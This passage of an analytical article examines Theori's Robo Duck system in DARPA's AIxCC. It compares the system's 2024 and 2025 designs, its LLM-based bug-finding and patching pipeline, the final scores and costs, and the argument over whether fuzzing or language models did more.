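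In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's PoVs, so a system could submit a patch for a vulnerability it had not managed to trigger. Three finalists, including Theori, built systems that did this.

The second flaw was the engineering each project required. DARPA had modelled the semifinal's format on OSS-Fuzz but changed it to suit its own projects, and the kernel needed a different kind of harness from the others. A team with good methods for finding bugs could therefore lose points because its system failed to build or run a project. The organisers switched to OSS-Fuzz itself for the final and, as the competitor lkmidas (2025) recalls, dropped the kernel.

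A semifinal ranking would therefore have reflected skill at finding vulnerabilities and preparation for particular projects, as well as the quality of a system's patches. Luck would also have affected the ranking, because systems found so few vulnerabilities. In the earlier example, the system that found and patched three vulnerabilities in three classes scored 6.9. Finding and patching one more in a fourth class would have raised its score by 40%, to 9.7.

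## Tyler Nighswander's account and the redesign for the 2025 final

Nighswander's known public statements about Robo Duck all date from July 2025 or later, after Theori had redesigned the system for the final, so any comments in them about 2024 are retrospective.

The earliest account is a podcast interview of 15 July 2025, CTF Radiooo's *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025). Nighswander and a colleague, Tim, discussed how the system looked for bugs, how easily it might break and how it would submit patches. The show notes call them returning guests, but their earlier appearance may not have been about AIxCC. The podcast's interview at the semifinal was with the captains of a rival team (CTF Radiooo, *AIxCC and ARTIPHISHELL with Shellphish's clasm and honululu*, 2024).

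AIxCC (2025) scheduled a talk by Nighswander on Robo Duck's architecture for DEF CON 33 in August 2025. According to OpenSSF's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), Nighswander was also due to discuss the lessons of AIxCC at a security conference in March 2026, with Andrew Carney and the leaders of the two teams that beat Theori.

After the results in August 2025, Nighswander told reporters that language models powered most of Theori's methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Nighswander added that the system "would still function" without its non-AI part. This makes sense if the non-AI part means fuzzing and conventional static analysis, but not if it means everything except the models, which needed ordinary software to build each project and run inputs. Nighswander's claim is also weaker than saying the system would have done equally well without fuzzing and static analysis.

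On DARPA's 22 September 2025 podcast, *AIxCC* (2025), Nighswander said the team had been fairly confident of finding planted vulnerabilities but was surprised when it ran the system on practice challenges and found real bugs that the software's maintainers did not know about. Nighswander, who had helped win the Cyber Grand Challenge, called AIxCC "a massive shift in what I think is possible".

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes some of these finds. In a practice round, Robo Duck found many unplanned ways to crash SQLite, at least two of which were security problems. SQLite's developers fixed those two on 5 August 2025.

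The system also found an unplanned bug in FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely. Theori had never found this bug by fuzzing, despite running fuzzers on many cores for many hours. A conventional, non-AI static analysis tool made the initial report, and a language model agent then wrote a PoV in 40 minutes for about $4.25. Theori wrote that the system had spotted the bug in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it. The $4.25 covers only one successful attempt, so the average cost per success must have been higher.

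### Was the system LLM-first from the start?

Theori wrote in August 2025 that it had chosen an LLM-first design "from the outset", with fuzzing and static analysis as backup. It said it did so because this was the most interesting way to build a system, the system would improve as models did, and LLM agents already looked promising for security work in 2023.

This doesn't fit well with Theori's September 2024 post, in which the models mainly supported older methods. In its 2025 post, Theori attributed a very similar method to other teams, which it said had taken "a more cautious approach" by using models to assist techniques such as fuzzing.

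Theori's descriptions suggest the following changes between the two systems:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Models supported static and dynamic analysis | Models also searched the code for bugs themselves |
| Writing PoVs | Theori did not describe the method | LLM agents wrote inputs, with fuzzing as another source |
| Writing patches | Models wrote them after a PoV was accepted | Models could start before there was a PoV |
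| Budget for models | $100 per project | $50,000 for 53 projects, or about $940 each |

The claim is therefore accurate for patching, which relied on language models in both years, but doubtful for finding bugs. Theori may have preferred an LLM-first design all along and compromised because of the semifinal's limits. In its 2024 post, Theori gave limited computing resources as a reason for the design, which partly supports this. The source code of both systems is public and would be better evidence than either post.

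Theori also overstated how unusual its 2025 system was. It wrote that no other team had used language models to write PoVs directly. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code of all seven finalists, found that five had agents for this. They do consider Theori's architecture the most agentic of the seven, meaning it left the most decisions to the models.

### From candidate bugs to patches

The 2025 system began by collecting possible bugs from several sources. One was Infer, a static analysis tool that reports operations it cannot prove safe. In Theori's setup, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms, and Theori did not use it for Java. Fuzzers were another source. When the fuzzers got stuck, an LLM agent looked for large areas of code they had never reached and wrote inputs to reach them.

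Language models also read the code directly. Some requests contained a single function with little context, while others contained several related files. The models answered each request in a single response, because agents that could look up more code would have cost too much to run over an entire project.

This is close to the simple approach that Theori had dismissed in 2024, and it still produced many false alarms. The 2025 system kept them at this stage, then used two filters to remove them.

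The first filter was a likelihood score that took little compute. A model had to answer in one word whether a reported bug was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. Robo Duck used the probability that the model gave to each answer, taking several samples because the probabilities varied a little between runs. It could then rank a report with a 90% probability of "likely" above one with 60%, although the model would usually give the same answer to both.

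An LLM agent that could browse the source code then reviewed the highest-scoring reports. It decided whether each bug was real and added details, such as the conditions an input had to meet to reach the bug. Robo Duck reviewed at most the top 20% of reports and stopped earlier if it reached a spending limit for the task.

Theori put the cost at about $0.001 to score a report and $0.50 to review one. For a project with 10,000 reports, the costs would be:

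| | Scoring | Agent review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all, review the top fifth | $10 | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| Review all | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |

These prices are approximate. For one planted bug in FreeRDP, scoring cost $0.004 and the review cost about $0.80. At those rates, the totals would be $1,640 for scoring and $8,000 for review.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how well the scores rank the reports. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 are real, the rate Theori gave for Infer. A random fifth would contain two of them on average. If the top-scoring fifth contains nine, each real bug found costs about $112 instead of $500, but the system misses the tenth.

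The semifinal's $100 budget would have paid for only 200 of these reviews, with nothing left for PoVs or patches. This makes it more plausible that the budget limited Theori in 2024. Even in the final, $1,010 would have been slightly more than one project's equal share of the model budget.

Reports that passed the review went to the agents that wrote PoVs. Part of this work was writing an input encoder, a small Python function that converts meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the format a harness expects. Robo Duck tested each encoder separately and reused it for other bugs reached through the same harness. The agent working on a particular bug could then focus on finding values that would trigger it. It could also query one agent that read the source code and another that used a debugger.

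Three of these agents worked on each bug at once, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. When one produced an input that crashed the program, Robo Duck stopped the other two. This cost more but saved time, which mattered because the points for a submission fell to half their full value as the deadline approached.

For the same reason, Robo Duck started writing a patch while the PoV agents were still working. If the agents later produced an input that got past the patch, it tried again with that input as a test. This happened with one of the SQLite bugs. If no PoV appeared, it could still submit the patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, it first waited at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success rate into account.

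### Third place in the final

Theori finished third and won $1.5 million. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted and 25 real ones.

A PoV was worth up to two points and a patch up to six. Teams could earn more by judging whether reports from static analysis tools were correct, and by linking a PoV to the patch for the same bug. This table compares the top three teams, using Zhang and colleagues' data:

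| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| PoV points, C | 52.6 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
| PoV points, Java | 27.0 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Patches, without duplicates | 37 | 24 | 63 |
| Correct patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Patch accuracy | 83.8% | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Points lost for inaccuracy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
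| Spending on cloud computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |

Theori submitted about as many correct patches as Trail of Bits, but it also submitted 43 wrong ones, compared with Trail of Bits's five. The rules were fairly lenient about wrong submissions. A team lost about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were. These figures match the fourth power of the error rate, which is tiny at low error rates and rises steeply at higher ones.

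Even so, without the penalty Theori would have scored 227.0 and taken second place, which paid $3 million. The 16.3 points it lost were worth about three correct patches, so submitting aggressively would have raised its score if it had produced at least four correct patches that a more careful system would have held back. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because Robo Duck wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Theori could probably have avoided many of them without giving up correct ones.

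Robo Duck also largely stopped scoring after the fourth of the final's seven phases. The most likely cause is Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues also found signs that Robo Duck was still working on projects from the first phase during the third. Trail of Bits had a similar problem after phase three. The main failures in Theori's own testing had also come from the supporting software, so the concern about brittleness raised in the July podcast was justified.

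Infosecurity Magazine reported that Theori spent the least per vulnerability patched, and that Carney called its approach "thrifty". Zhang and colleagues' data confirm this, with Theori's total spending at about $1,600 per correct patch, compared with $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. But spending did not affect the score, and Theori left more than three-quarters of its budget unused.

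These amounts are not comparable with the lower average of $152 per successful task that DARPA announced. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures contain only about 430 correct submissions of all kinds, excluding duplicates. DARPA probably counted duplicates as successes. One team, Lacrosse, sent more than 1,200 PoVs for the same vulnerability.

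### The case for fuzzing

Shortly before the results, Trail of Bits asked in *AIxCC finals* (2025) whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. The top two teams had both chosen to supplement them. Team Atlanta included any technique that found something the others missed, so it ran several kinds of fuzzer alongside its LLM agents. According to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the team's members were initially sceptical of AI but came to use it to strengthen fuzzing and symbolic execution. Trail of Bits also built a hybrid, as its engineer Michael Brown explained in OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 3* (2026). The system divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where traditional tools fell short.

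The best evidence for their approach is that ordinary fuzzing can find many vulnerabilities without a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzers on the final's challenges for up to six hours per harness and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities over three runs. They estimate that a system that reliably combined this fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

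Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. Six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 planted vulnerabilities that the fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these finds largely to language models, since few teams had added much else to their fuzzers.

Theori's results fit this pattern. It earned fewer PoV points in C than the top two teams, but the most of any team in Java. Each PoV earned at most two points, so Theori must have proved at least 16 vulnerabilities to earn its 31.6 points in Java. It did not use Infer there, and fuzzing alone does poorly on Java, so language models probably found most of them. This is good evidence, at least for Java, for Nighswander's claim that the system could function without its non-AI part. Theori's lead over Team Atlanta in Java is less informative,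 because a fault kept Team Atlanta's system from working on any of the challenges from Apache POI, a library for Office documents. Those challenges contained 7 of the 23 planted Java vulnerabilities.

The overall ranking is weak evidence that fuzzing-based designs are better. Team Atlanta kept scoring through all seven phases while its two closest rivals stalled, and nobody has run the systems with individual parts removed to see what each contributed. Several of the study's authors also belonged to Team Atlanta, although the scores came from the organisers. The top two teams both spent more on language models than Theori did, so by that measure they did not rely on them less.

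### Would better models improve the system for free?

Theori expected an LLM-first system to benefit for "free" as models improved. Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Conference Intel's *Black-hat LLMs* (2026) summarises a talk by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had found serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other open-source software by starting Claude with a single command. The semifinal systems had struggled most with the kernel. According to Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), the talk was about Claude Opus 4.6, and within weeks Anthropic had announced a newer model that was already identifying hundreds of bug fixes in critical software.

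This supports Theori's bet on the models, but it makes Theori's software look less important. Much of Robo Duck's pipeline compensated for models that were too expensive or unreliable to search a large project by themselves. If a general model can search one with almost no supporting software, anyone with access to that model gets the same benefit. But Carlini had hundreds of possible bugs that he had not had time to check. Robo Duck's PoV agents automated that kind of checking, which remains useful however good the model is at spotting bugs.

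In April 2026, Theori argued that good supporting software matters more than having the most advanced model. It compared the published results of Anthropic's Mythos model with what widely available models could do inside more elaborate software. This is compatible with its earlier prediction, since better models and better software can each improve results without a change in the other. Theori has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells Xint Code, a code-scanning tool that it advertises as completely "LLM-native" in *Xint Code Demonstrates Human-like Discovery and Prioritization of Business Logic Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the models.

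Better models might have written fewer bad patches in the final, but they would not have stopped a disk from filling up unless Theori had also used them to manage the infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues note that no team had tried using language models to make its pipeline more robust in this way.

The most direct test of the prediction would be to run the 2025 version of Robo Duck on the same challenges with newer models and no other changes. Theori's more recent discoveries are weaker evidence because they come from newer products. In April 2026, Theori reported that finding, assessing and fixing a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of Python, had taken less than 45 minutes of human work with Xint Code. In November 2026, Xint described how it disclosed a serious flaw in Nginx, one of the semifinal's five projects.
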